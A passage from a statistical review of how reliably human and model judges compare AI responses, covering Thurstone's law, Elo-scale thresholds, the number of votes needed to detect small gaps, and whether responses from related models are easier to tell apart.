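This calculation predicts that both groups are unanimous on 23% of pairs, but the actual figure is 27.6%. Assuming that some pairs are easier to judge than others would correct this, and would probably also lower the predicted differences between the groups. So experts and crowd workers may differ somewhat, but the headline figures alone don't show that they do.

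Jha's other evidence that crowd workers and experts differ comes from three model judges, which agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the two groups were interchangeable, such a gap would arise only by chance. Its cause is unclear. Jha had suggested that noise in the labels weakens the effect, which would mean the steadiest model judge should show the largest gap. It showed the smallest, and Jha withdrew the explanation.

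Another result seems to be only weak evidence against limited discrimination. Jha sorted the pairs into thirds by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. Expert and crowd majorities differed about equally often in each third, on 48.1% of pairs from the closest models, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% from the most widely separated models. If close quality caused the disagreement, the closest models should have produced the most. But a model's overall quality is an average over many prompts, and the best and worst of the six models were only about 20 percentage points apart in win rate, so even the most widely separated models must often have produced responses of similar quality to a given prompt. Jha also notes that restricting the main analysis to unanimous groups favours easy pairs, so that analysis provides the least evidence about close ones.

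### What the residual contains

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked about nine people to rate each of 200 responses from 1 to 100, either as text or as synthetic speech. The responses came in pairs, two to each of 100 PRISM prompts. The statistical model divides the variation in ratings into a part for the response, a part for the judge, and a residual for everything else. For 30 of the prompts, the variances are:

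| Source of variance | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 59.4 (8%) | 108.6 (17%) |
| Judge | 170.9 (24%) | 163.5 (26%) |
| Residual | 470.2 (67%) | 356.8 (57%) |

Differences between responses explain only 8% of the variance for text here, but 24% across all 100 prompts. The judge term reflects how generously each judge scores, which cancels out when the same judge compares two responses.

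The residual can contain differences of taste as well as noise, because the model has no term for a particular judge's reaction to a particular response. If a judge dislikes bullet points and marks a response down for using them, the deduction goes into the residual, together with the effect of a distracted moment. Each judge rated a response only once, and telling the two apart would require a second rating from the same judge.

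Given these variances, two text responses drawn at random from this subset typically differ in quality by about 11 points (√(2 × 59.4)). One judge's rating difference typically differs from the judges' average difference by about 31 points (√(2 × 470.2)). In Thurstone's equation, those 31 points would be the comparison noise, but an unknown part of them may reflect differences in taste.

Broukhim and colleagues also compared one person's ratings with the whole panel's average on text pairs grouped by the gap between a model judge's ratings. Pairs with small gaps are probably close. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, the person and the panel favoured the same response 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. In the fifth with the largest gaps, they did so 78% of the time. The chance-level agreement on small-gap pairs could arise because individuals are guessing or because they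 have firm but opposing tastes.

### Preferences constructed on the spot

Some judges may have no preference until someone asks for one. Psychologists say people construct such preferences from whatever considerations come to mind. In a well-known experiment, people chose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the idea of constructed preferences to 14 of the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Thurstone would have called it an ambiguous stimulus. If considerations come to mind at random, constructing a preference is one way a discriminal dispersion can arise. The researchers acknowledge that a very unstable constructed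 preference can produce the same ratings as no preference.

Changing the wording makes for a better test. In PluriHarms, another public dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of judges' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. No one rated the same wording twice, so it isn't clear how many would have differed anyway. The averages give some indication:

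| Request | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average for each wording |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 80 and 65 |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 22% | 48 and 49 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6 and 6 |

The reactor ratings shifted in one direction, as expected if the wording matters or if the two requests are not quite equivalent. The app ratings varied nearly as much, but the differences cancelled out, as expected from random fluctuation.

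Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency can't be symmetric noise, because the less consistent half of the judges gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. The limits of the scale could contribute to this, since a judge who rates most requests near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. At most, the PluriHarms results show that some harm ratings depend on wording. They involve single requests, so they don't show whether judges construct their preferences between two close responses.

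### A retest for close pairs

To separate noise from taste, several judges would have to compare the same close pairs twice. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons, but each judged answers to their own questions, so no pair had a second judge. The researchers also used only the "much better" pairs in later model tests, because participants were so inconsistent on the "slightly better" ones. MultiPref has four judges for each pair, but each judged the pair only once.

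The necessary study could be fairly small. If a group splits evenly and taste accounts for a quarter of the variance, judges should repeat their choices 58% of the time. About 155 independent repeats would put that figure two standard errors above 50%. If taste accounts for a tenth, judges should repeat their choices 53% of the time, and the study would need about 1,000 repeats. Response times might also help, since a judge with a firm preference should usually decide faster than one who sees little difference.

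## How small a quality gap can judges detect?

A single judgment of a close pair is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, but thousands of judgments together can reveal a preference that no individual judge would show consistently. By convention, the limit for a single judgment is the just-noticeable difference (JND), the gap at which judges pick the better response 75% of the time. Pooled judgments have no fixed limit as long as their errors are independent, because collecting more votes makes smaller gaps detectable.

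### The 75% point on the Elo scale

Arena reports its ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two systems differ by a given number of points, the higher-rated one should win a decisive vote (a vote for one of the two responses, not a tie) with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

The Elo scale is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one unit of Bradley-Terry score equal to about 174 Elo points. A system that leads by 20 points should win 52.9% of decisive votes. It needs a lead of about 191 points to win 75%, so that lead is the just-noticeable difference (JND) for a single vote.

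It isn't the JND of any one person, because each vote usually involves a new prompt, new responses and a different visitor. Besides differences in taste (ω) and comparison noise (σ_d), the gap between two systems varies from prompt to prompt, say with standard deviation κ. If all three are independent and follow normal curves, the better system wins a vote with probability

P = Φ(Δ / √(κ² + ω² + σ_d²)),

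where Δ is now the average gap over prompts and judges. With σ_d and ω at 1 and κ at 2, the average gap has to be 1.65 for the better system to win 75% of votes. One judge who compares the same two responses repeatedly needs a gap of only 0.67.

A system with a 191-point lead wins 75% of the votes, which can happen even if no judge found any comparison difficult. The system could be plainly better on three quarters of the prompts and plainly worse on the rest. Similarly, two systems with the same rating may seldom produce responses that are close in quality.

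### How many votes a small gap needs

Let n people vote independently, each favouring the better system with probability p. When p is near ½, the standard error of that system's share of the votes is about 1/(2√n). The usual 5% two-sided test declares a difference if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (80% power), p has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line:

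p − ½ = (1.96 + 0.84) / (2√n).

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 1.96 / (p − ½)².

The 1.96 in this result is 2.80²/4, and its match with the 1.96 in the test is a coincidence.

| Lead in Elo points | Share of votes for the better system | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 35 | 55% | 780 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 |
| 191 | 75% | 31 |

For small leads, each Elo point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the winning share. Halving a small gap therefore halves p − ½ and quadruples the number of votes needed. About half the votes in the table are enough to put the expected result two standard errors from 50%, but a study of that size will miss the difference about half the time.

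If judges lapse and cast a fifth of their votes at random, p − ½ shrinks by a fifth and the study needs 56% more votes.

### Margins in real comparisons

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to public votes. It uses 90% power, which raises the constant from 1.96 to 2.63. The data include 34 pairs of systems from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench, where judges compare answers to a fixed set of prompts.

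| | Arena: winner's share | Arena: votes needed | MT-Bench: winner's share | MT-Bench: votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (close) | 58% | 395 | 55% | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 69% | 73 | 69% | 75 |
| Median | 82% | 26 | 79% | 32 |

Most of these comparisons are easy to settle. The winner's share was 60% or less in only six of the Arena pairs and three of the MT-Bench pairs, so Lee's claim that most comparisons have small margins doesn't fit these figures. Settling a typical close pair takes about 500 votes on Arena and about 1,900 on MT-Bench. Lee also notes that Arena comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so the 34 pairs may understate how common close ones are.

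Lee also concludes that fixed prompts make differences easier to detect, because results vary less from prompt to prompt. The evidence for this is mixed. MT-Bench did better when Lee compared the two sources at equal numbers of votes, but its margins in the table are no larger than Arena's. Lee also reports 1.5 times as much variance between prompts in Arena. However, nearly every Arena prompt appears only once for a given pair of systems, so each prompt's win rate is either 0 or 1, and the variance between prompts includes all the noise from judges. MT-Bench has several votes per question, so judge noise can be separated from real differences between prompts. This may explain at least part of Arena's higher variance.

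Choosing prompts more cleverly seems to save few votes. Lee proves that if a system's advantage is spread evenly over all types of prompt, no way of allocating votes does substantially better than allocating them in proportion to how common each type is. If the advantage is concentrated in a few types, a researcher can collect a few votes on every type and then collect the rest where the differences look largest. When Lee simulated this with existing votes, the average chance of detecting a difference rose only from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench and did not rise on Arena.

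Lee recommends first estimating the margin with a pilot study of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, a system wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies that the full study needs about 730. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%, so the pilot is compatible both with a gap that fewer than 70 votes could detect and with no gap. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest gap worth detecting and calculate the number of votes from that.

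Close comparisons also occur outside chat. In Lee's data, the winner's share was 60% or less in 14% of 5,016 image comparisons and in 27 of 66 pairs of code-writing systems, even though the code judges could run the programs. These counts are rough because they include comparisons with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, two equal systems would produce a winner's share above 60% about a third of the time.

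### Errors that judges share

Pooling votes cancels errors only if they differ from vote to vote. If system A deserves a 20-point lead, but B gains 30 points because judges prefer its longer answers, the votes will settle on a 10-point lead for B. After 9,500 votes, the test will probably identify B as better, and more votes will only make this wrong result look more certain.

Even a very weak correlation between votes limits how small a preference a study can detect. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, then n votes are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. Lee calculates that detecting a 55% preference with 90% power takes 1,051 independent votes. If ρ is 0.0001, it takes 1,174 votes. If ρ is 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because they are never equivalent to more than 1,000 independent ones.

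Lee checked for correlation in Arena by allowing votes on the same prompt to be correlated. The standard errors hardly changed, but over 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote for a given pair of systems, so this adjustment could hardly have affected them. The check doesn't cover correlation between votes on different prompts, which could arise if the same visitor votes many times.

### A slight preference between similar abstracts

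Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for a very small preference among judges for text containing certain words. They suspected that this preference leads AI models to overuse those words. To find such words, they compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training that included human preferences. Words such as "nuanced" and "underscore" were far more common in the later version's writing.

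They then had the later version write hundreds of scientific abstracts of about 100 words from the same keywords. From each set they paired an abstract that scored low for these words with one that scored high. The two had the same subject and nearly the same length, but were written separately rather than made by swapping a few words in one text. The researchers recruited 400 people and excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks. This left 4,039 choices between the abstracts in 30 pairs.

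Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This preference equals about 17 Elo points, or less than a tenth of a JND. Detecting it takes about 3,400 independent votes by the formula above, so the study seems large enough, and the preference was significant in a standard test (p < 0.01).

But these choices weren't independent, because each participant judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 choices. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and it too gave 52.4%. They reported this result as highly significant, but their test compared it with 0% instead of 50%, the rate expected by chance. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the preference only 1.5 standard errors above chance (p ≈ 0.13), with a 95% interval from 49% to 55%. The 4,039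 choices gave about as much information about the overall preference as 1,000 independent ones would have. The preference may be real, but the experiment doesn't establish that it extends beyond these 30 pairs.

The average may also hide larger preferences in opposite directions. When the abstract with more overused words included "nuanced", participants chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that the word may have put people off. With 135 choices per pair, the study could reliably detect a preference within a single pair only if participants chose one abstract at least about 62% of the time.

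### Using the stated strength of a preference

Some datasets record how strongly each judge preferred the chosen response, which could help identify close pairs without thousands of votes. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether these ratings predict another judge's choice. They used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which judges rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3 in either direction. The researchers set aside one judge's vote at a time and kept the case only if all the other judges preferred the same response. They then checked whether the set-aside vote matched.

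| Average strength stated by the other judges | Votes set aside | Same preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger stated preferences predict more agreement. Agreement is 3.65 percentage points higher in the top group than in the bottom group (95% interval 3.0 to 4.3). But the bottom group's 96% agreement is surprisingly high for slight preferences. If all its pairs were equally difficult, the two responses in each pair would be about 2.7 just-noticeable differences (JNDs) apart.

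This is partly because requiring the other judges to be unanimous removes many close pairs. But that can't easily explain the 100% in the upper groups, where none of the 3,929 votes went the other way. If judges had chosen at random just 1% of the time, about 20 votes should have gone the other way. Perhaps the dataset's makers removed strongly conflicting judgments before releasing it, which would make judges look more reliable than they are.

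Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a larger quality gap from lower noise. Choices alone can't either. A judge may call one response slightly better because the two differ little, or because they differ considerably but are hard to assess.

### Thresholds in machine translation

Automatic metrics are formulas or trained models that score machine translations. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked how far apart two systems' scores must be for people to notice a difference in quality. For 6,530 pairs of systems, they calculated how often the metric and human raters ranked the two in the same order.

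BLEU, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, agreed with people 75% of the time when scores differed by 1.79 points. CometKiwi, a trained metric that needs no reference, reached 75% agreement at a difference of 0.42 points and 90% at 0.85 points, a level BLEU never reached.

These 75% points resemble JNDs, but they also depend on how good the metric is. People may see a difference and still disagree with BLEU about which system is better. The thresholds also change with the systems being compared. A 2-point BLEU lead matched the human ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when different teams had built them. Kocmi and colleagues also found that testing on more sentences made a result more statistically significant but left the average score difference about the same.

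Later translation studies, such as *Error Span Annotation* and *Contrastive ESA*, measured human variation more directly.

### Do model judges have the same limit?

Developers can set up a model judge to give the same answer whenever it receives the same input. This removes retest noise, but the judge can still be wrong about close pairs. Its errors are the same each time, so asking it again doesn't average them out.

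Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs. The automatic scores came from model judges, reward models, and language models' estimates of how predictable each response was. All three correlated less well with human ratings when the researchers looked only at responses of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because developers usually train models on responses that differ more clearly.

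However, some of this drop would occur even if the automatic scores were equally accurate throughout, because a correlation depends on both the size of the errors and how much the responses differ. If scores correlate at 0.60 with human ratings across all responses, the correlation falls to about 0.35 in a subset where the ratings are half as spread out, even if the errors stay the same. A human judge's correlation with everyone else's average would fall in the same way. Having 25 people rate each response should allow researchers to calculate the drop for individual people and compare it with the drop for models. Without that comparison, the results show that model judges also have trouble telling close responses apart, but not that they have more trouble than people do.

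The responses that are hard for people to judge may also not be the ones that are hard for models. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied 1,600 summaries of news articles, each rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities by eight people and 17 model judges. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and which of the four qualities was being rated. They counted a case as hard if the actual ratings were often far from the predictions.

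People and model judges agreed moderately on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but much less on which cases were hard (0.15). When the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for difficulty.

These low correlations for difficulty probably understate the overlap between the cases that are hard for models and those that are hard for people, because an average over three or eight human ratings is a noisy measure of difficulty. Differences between the four qualities are harder to attribute to noise. On whether a summary's claims matched the article, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for people. On whether the summary was well organised, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts against a source may be especially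 hard for models, while people may apply more varied standards to organisation.

The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so stronger model judges may behave differently. The raters also scored each summary separately, so the study doesn't measure the smallest gap between two responses that a model judge could detect. To measure that, researchers could give model judges pairs that many people have compared, and record how often the models choose the more popular response as the human vote gets closer to even.

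## Are near-identical responses harder to compare than dissimilar ones?

Near-identical responses can be easier to compare than dissimilar ones. If two answers about the Apollo programme are the same word for word, except that one dates the first Moon landing to 1968 and the other gives the correct year, 1969, a judge who notices the dates and knows the right one should have no trouble choosing. Two essays on parking charges may have hardly a sentence in common, but if readers on average find them equally good, even careful reading won't produce a reliable choice between them, because they are so close in quality.

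Similarity can affect a judge's accuracy only when one response is better. Thurstone's law predicts that shared content makes a given quality gap easier to see. Votes on related AI models fit this prediction, but the evidence on individual responses is much weaker.

### How shared content cancels

In Thurstone's equation, r is the correlation between the fluctuations in the two responses' perceived quality. When both dispersions equal σ, the comparison noise is

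σ_d = σ√(2(1 − r)).

Suppose a judge's impression of each response is the sum of an impression of the shared text and an impression of the rest. If the judge finds the shared text duller than usual one day, both impressions drop by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change. In this simple model, r is the fraction of the variance in the judge's impression of each response that comes from the shared text.

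| r | Comparison noise | JND | Better response chosen at a gap of 0.2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41σ | 0.95σ | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 0.67σ | 58% |
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | 0.30σ | 67% |
| 0.98 | 0.20σ | 0.13σ | 84% |

The benefit comes almost entirely at high correlations. It hardly helps the judge if two responses share half their variance, but if they share 98% of it, the just-noticeable difference (JND) falls to a seventh.

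Thurstone expected r to be near zero for complex specimens, but different people had written or drawn his specimens, so they shared no content. His full law allowed every pair its own r, but he gave this up because each new pair would add an unknown and the equations would have no solution. Assuming one r for all pairs is reasonable for handwriting specimens but less so for AI responses, where some pairs share nearly every sentence and others share none.

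One of Thurstone's arguments suggests that near-identical responses could be harder to compare. He thought contrast, which makes r negative, was probably strongest when specimens have no other differences to distract from the one being judged. But he also expected contrast to be slight when that difference is small, so it probably doesn't offset much of the cancellation.

### Noise that varies between pairs

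If r varies between pairs, a single score per response no longer describes judges' choices. For example, a corrected answer, its uncorrected original and an unrelated answer might have average qualities of 0.4σ, 0.2σ and 0, with r equal to 0.98 for the corrected answer and its original and 0 for the other pairs. The corrected answer would then beat the original 84% of the time, the original would beat the unrelated answer 56% of the time, and the corrected answer would beat the unrelated one 61% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score, would predict 87% for the third figure from the first two.

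This matters for reward models because they use the same formula. Both steps in the example are quality gaps of 0.2σ, but a reward model that learned each percentage separately would put the near-identical pair 1.67 points apart and the unrelated pair 0.23 points apart. It would treat the correction as seven times the improvement only because the judges saw it more clearly.

Psychologists use the term "simple scalability" for the assumption that each option has one position on a scale and that two options' positions alone determine how often people choose each. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo challenged it in 1969, arguing that similar options are easier to compare. The moderate utility model builds this in by dividing the difference in value by a distance:

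P(x preferred) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)).

Here u is an option's value, F is a rising curve, and d measures how dissimilar or hard to compare two options are. Like any distance, d must satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from x to z can't exceed the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. The economists Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proved that choices fit this model exactly when they obey a condition called moderate stochastic transitivity. If people choose x over y and y over z at least half the time, they must either choose x over z more often than the smaller of those two rates, or choose at the same rate in all three comparisons. The choices among the three answers above meet this condition, since 61% exceeds 56%, but simple scalability would require at least 84%.

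Thurstone's law also belongs to this family, with the comparison noise as the distance. According to *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), several other well-known models of choice do too, including the probit model, which is the economists' version of Thurstone's law.

### When advantages conflict

Dissimilar options may also be hard to compare for reasons other than correlated noise. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) attribute the difficulty to weighing advantages against disadvantages. In one of their examples, a phone plan costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. It is easy to compare with a plan at $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, because paying five cents more a month saves a dollar on every gigabyte. Comparing it with a plan at $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte takes some arithmetic.

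One measure of how easy a comparison is divides the overall difference in value by the sum of the differences on each feature, ignoring their signs. Suppose one essay is better than another by 5 points for argument and worse by 4 for style. The overall difference is 1, the sum is 9, and the ratio is 0.11. If a corrected answer gains 1 point for accuracy and is otherwise unchanged, the overall difference and the sum are both 1, so the ratio is 1, its maximum. Economists call this dominance, meaning that one option is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one.

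One essay can dominate another without being similar to it. If it is better in every respect, the ratio is also 1, even if the two share no sentences. On this account, shared text makes comparison easier because it leaves fewer features that could favor different responses.

Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on choices between phone plans, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. They ran new experiments for the phone plans and dated payments, with more than 66,000 decisions. Each participant made 50 choices, including 10 repeated problems. The lottery data came from earlier studies with over a million decisions. Participants contradicted their earlier choice about 15 percentage points more often on the problems with the most difficult tradeoffs than on those with the easiest.

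With the phone plans, the contradiction rate rose from about 5% near dominance to over 20% at the lowest ratios. If repeated choices are independent and problems at the same ratio are equally hard, participants made their usual choice about 97% of the time on the easiest problems and at most 89% of the time on the hardest. Because one plan was always cheaper for the customer in question, Shubatt and Yang knew the exact difference in value. Controlling for that difference didn't change the result, so the hard problems weren't simply the ones where the two plans cost nearly the same.

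These results support the idea that dissimilar options are harder to compare at the same gap, but the measure doesn't apply directly to AI responses. It makes every case of dominance equally easy, however small the improvement. For lifted weights, where only the weight differs, it would imply that people can tell 100 g from 101 g as reliably as 100 g from 200 g. This isn't a problem for phone plans, because the prices are printed side by side, but a judge comparing two long answers has to find the differences first. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that some cases of dominance are more obvious than others and that their measure doesn't account for this.

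### Similarity or mixed tastes?

Differences of taste can produce the same pattern in pooled choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks. They preferred KitKat to M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's to Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat to Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. Even if no one found any comparison difficult, these figures would arise if roughly half the group always wanted chocolate, the rest mostly wanted fruit, and most people preferred KitKat to M&M's. The figures therefore don't establish that the two chocolate snacks are easier to compare because they're alike.

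Si worked out which choice patterns a mixture of people could produce if each person obeyed simple scalability. For example, suppose everyone in a group has fixed preferences. If 90% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, at least 80% must have both preferences, so at least 80% should choose A over C. If only 60% did, mixed tastes could not be the only explanation.

In the snack data, 42% of all sets of three snacks violated simple scalability when Si treated the group as one person. Moderate utility still left 11% of the sets unexplained, while mixed tastes explained them all. Other answers from the same people make mixed tastes a more credible explanation. They compared some snacks with a reference snack ten times each, and in the two comparisons that Si examined, 26 of the 31 people gave the same answer all ten times, though they often disagreed with each other. Mixed tastes also explained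 a second dataset better than varying difficulty did. In that dataset, people judged which distorted image looked more like an original. But mixed tastes could explain the data without being the actual cause, and similarity may still have made some of these comparisons easier.

Si's objection applies wherever researchers pool single choices from many people, as with votes on Arena. It doesn't explain Shubatt and Yang's contradiction rates, which come from comparing each person's choice with their own earlier choice on randomly assigned problems.

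### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models to test whether people distinguish related models more sharply than unrelated ones. AI models come in families. A lab may release several dated versions of one model, several sizes of one generation, and a new generation every year or so. The researchers labelled these relationships before looking at the votes and added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry model:

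log-odds of i beating j = k(s_i − s_j).

For unrelated models, k is 1. If k is 1.37, votes are as lopsided as they would be between unrelated models with a 37% larger score gap. This raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

| Relationship | Pairs of models | k, ties excluded (95% interval) | k, ties included | k in 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.21 | 1.24 |
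| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Generations from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.13 | 1.17 |

In the main analysis, the multiplier was larger for more closely related models. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% expected from their records against the same other models. Winning 75% of decisive votes requires a 191-point Elo lead over an unrelated model, but would require a lead of only about 139 points over an earlier version of the same model.

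Under Thurstone's law, the multipliers correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 if unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, or 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44 if unrelated models already have a correlation of 0.3. All of these are far below the 0.9 or more at which shared content makes a large difference.

Related models also tied more often, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Lower comparison noise should produce both more ties and more lopsided results among the remaining votes, if people call a tie whenever the perceived difference is below some fixed size. For responses of about equal quality, noise would have to fall by 22% to raise ties from 35% to 44%. The same reduction would make the remaining votes about 1.4 times as lopsided, close to the measured 1.37 for versions. For sizes, the same calculation gives 1.35, a little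 above the measured 1.26. This check is rough because related models also tend to have closer scores, and Arena's ties include votes that both responses are bad.

The effect held in most of the other checks, including when Bakshi and colleagues analysed only English prompts, separated code from other prompts, or rescored each model weekly to allow for changes over time. Arena samples new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors, which might have distorted the results. But leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

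The 2025 data are a weaker confirmation. They cover 53 newer models but contain less than a tenth as many votes. The three multipliers together differ significantly from 1, but none is clearly above 1 on its own. MultiPref, where the researchers assigned model pairs at random, gave multipliers of 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for models from one lab, but both intervals include 1.

The correction also helps less with new data than the multipliers suggest. In the older data, ordinary scores made the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even on held-out votes. But multipliers learned from the older votes didn't detectably improve predictions of the winners in the 2025 votes. The leaderboard's order hardly changes either, since about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction is mainly useful for deciding whether a new version of a model beats the old one. Bakshi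 and colleagues' simulations suggest asking people to compare the two directly, because votes against other models leave an error of about 2.5 percentage points in the estimated win rate, no matter how many votes there are.

### From related models to similar responses

The multipliers don't isolate the noise in a single judgment, because Arena votes also reflect variation between prompts (κ) and differences in taste (ω). Both are probably smaller when the models are related. Related models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, and someone who dislikes one version's bullet points will probably dislike the other's. With σ_d and ω at 1, reducing κ from 2 to 1.1 would alone produce a multiplier of 1.37, without making any individual comparison easier.

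Bakshi and colleagues found some evidence that wording matters. In the 2025 data, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording. Once they took wording into account, whether two models were related added almost nothing to the prediction. In the 2024 data, similarity of formatting was the best predictor, and whether the models were related still improved the prediction. Similarity of meaning predicted less than wording or formatting in both years. But the researchers averaged each measure over all the responses from a pair of models, and didn't test whether votes are more lopsided on the particular prompts where two models write alike.

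In one experiment, eight models answered 200 prompts, and four model judges chose the best of three answers. If two answers share most of their noise, they look good or bad together, so adding a near-copy of an answer should take votes mainly from the original, just as a new blue bus takes passengers mainly from the red bus and few from cars in economists' standard example. With all prompts pooled, adding a related answer instead of an unrelated one raised the odds of the third answer (neither the original nor the addition) against the original by about 11%. Within individual prompts, the increase was about 3%, and the interval included zero. Related models also tended to win on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.35 for versions of the same model and 0.09 for unrelated models, so some of the pooled effect probably comes from strengths and weaknesses that related models share across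 prompts.

Human ratings give a more direct estimate of r. In PRISM, people rated up to four answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues measured how strongly two answers' ratings moved together, above or below their models' averages. The correlation was 0.50 for different versions of a model, 0.27 for different sizes and 0.33 for other models from the same lab. For unrelated models it was 0.14, not far from the zero that Thurstone assumed. But the figure for versions comes from only two pairs of models, and all the correlations include prompts that were easy or hard for both models.

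The least favourable evidence comes from the data most relevant to reward models, a 2020 dataset in which trained labellers compared pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. In some pairs, both summaries came from the same model, as in much of the data that developers use to train reward models. Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for these pairs, but only 1.02 and 1.08 when they analysed the two parts of the data separately. Among all pairs written by models, k fell by about 7% for each standard deviation increase in similarity of meaning, the opposite of the pattern on Arena. The researchers consider the test inconclusive and present the idea that reward models misjudge near-identical pairs only as a hypothesis.

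### Finding the difference

Outside an experiment, the quality gap tends to shrink as responses become more alike. Suppose each response consists of 100 passages, and the judge's impressions of them fluctuate independently. Two responses that differ in one passage have a tenth of the comparison noise of two that differ in all 100. But if the passages also vary independently in quality, the typical gap is a tenth as large too. The judge would then pick the better response about as often in either kind of pair.

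Some noise doesn't come from the text, for instance when the judge loses patience between the first response and the second. This noise doesn't shrink as the gap between the responses narrows, so typical near-identical pairs should be somewhat harder to judge than typical dissimilar ones. The Apollo answers are an exception because changing a single digit corrects a factual error.

This assumes that the judge finds the passage that differs. In the example with r at 0.98, a judge who always finds it picks the better response 84% of the time. A judge who finds it in half the comparisons and guesses in the rest is right 67% of the time. A judge who finds it in fewer than about one comparison in six would do better with two unrelated responses at the same gap. Judges do overlook flaws, and a wrong date in the middle of a long answer is easy to miss.

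## Do quality gaps become harder to see as responses improve?

Responses from strong models might be harder to compare than responses from weak ones for three reasons. The quality gap (Δ) between strong models' responses may be smaller. Judges may be less sensitive to the same gap when both responses are good, just as people need a larger difference to tell two heavy weights apart. Or the remaining flaws may be ones that judges lack the skill or patience to find.

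Only a loss of sensitivity would resemble Weber's law. The distinction matters in practice because extra votes can reveal a small gap but not a flaw that no judge finds.

### When nearly every response is good

Judges can look incompetent when the answers they score are close in quality. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people scored 100 answers from a system that answers questions using documents it retrieves. They rated faithfulness to the sources, relevance, and quality of the retrieved documents from 1 to 5. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.50 for relevance and 0.60 for retrieval, but only 0.01 for faithfulness. The researchers attribute the low figure to a ceiling effect, because almost every answer was faithful.

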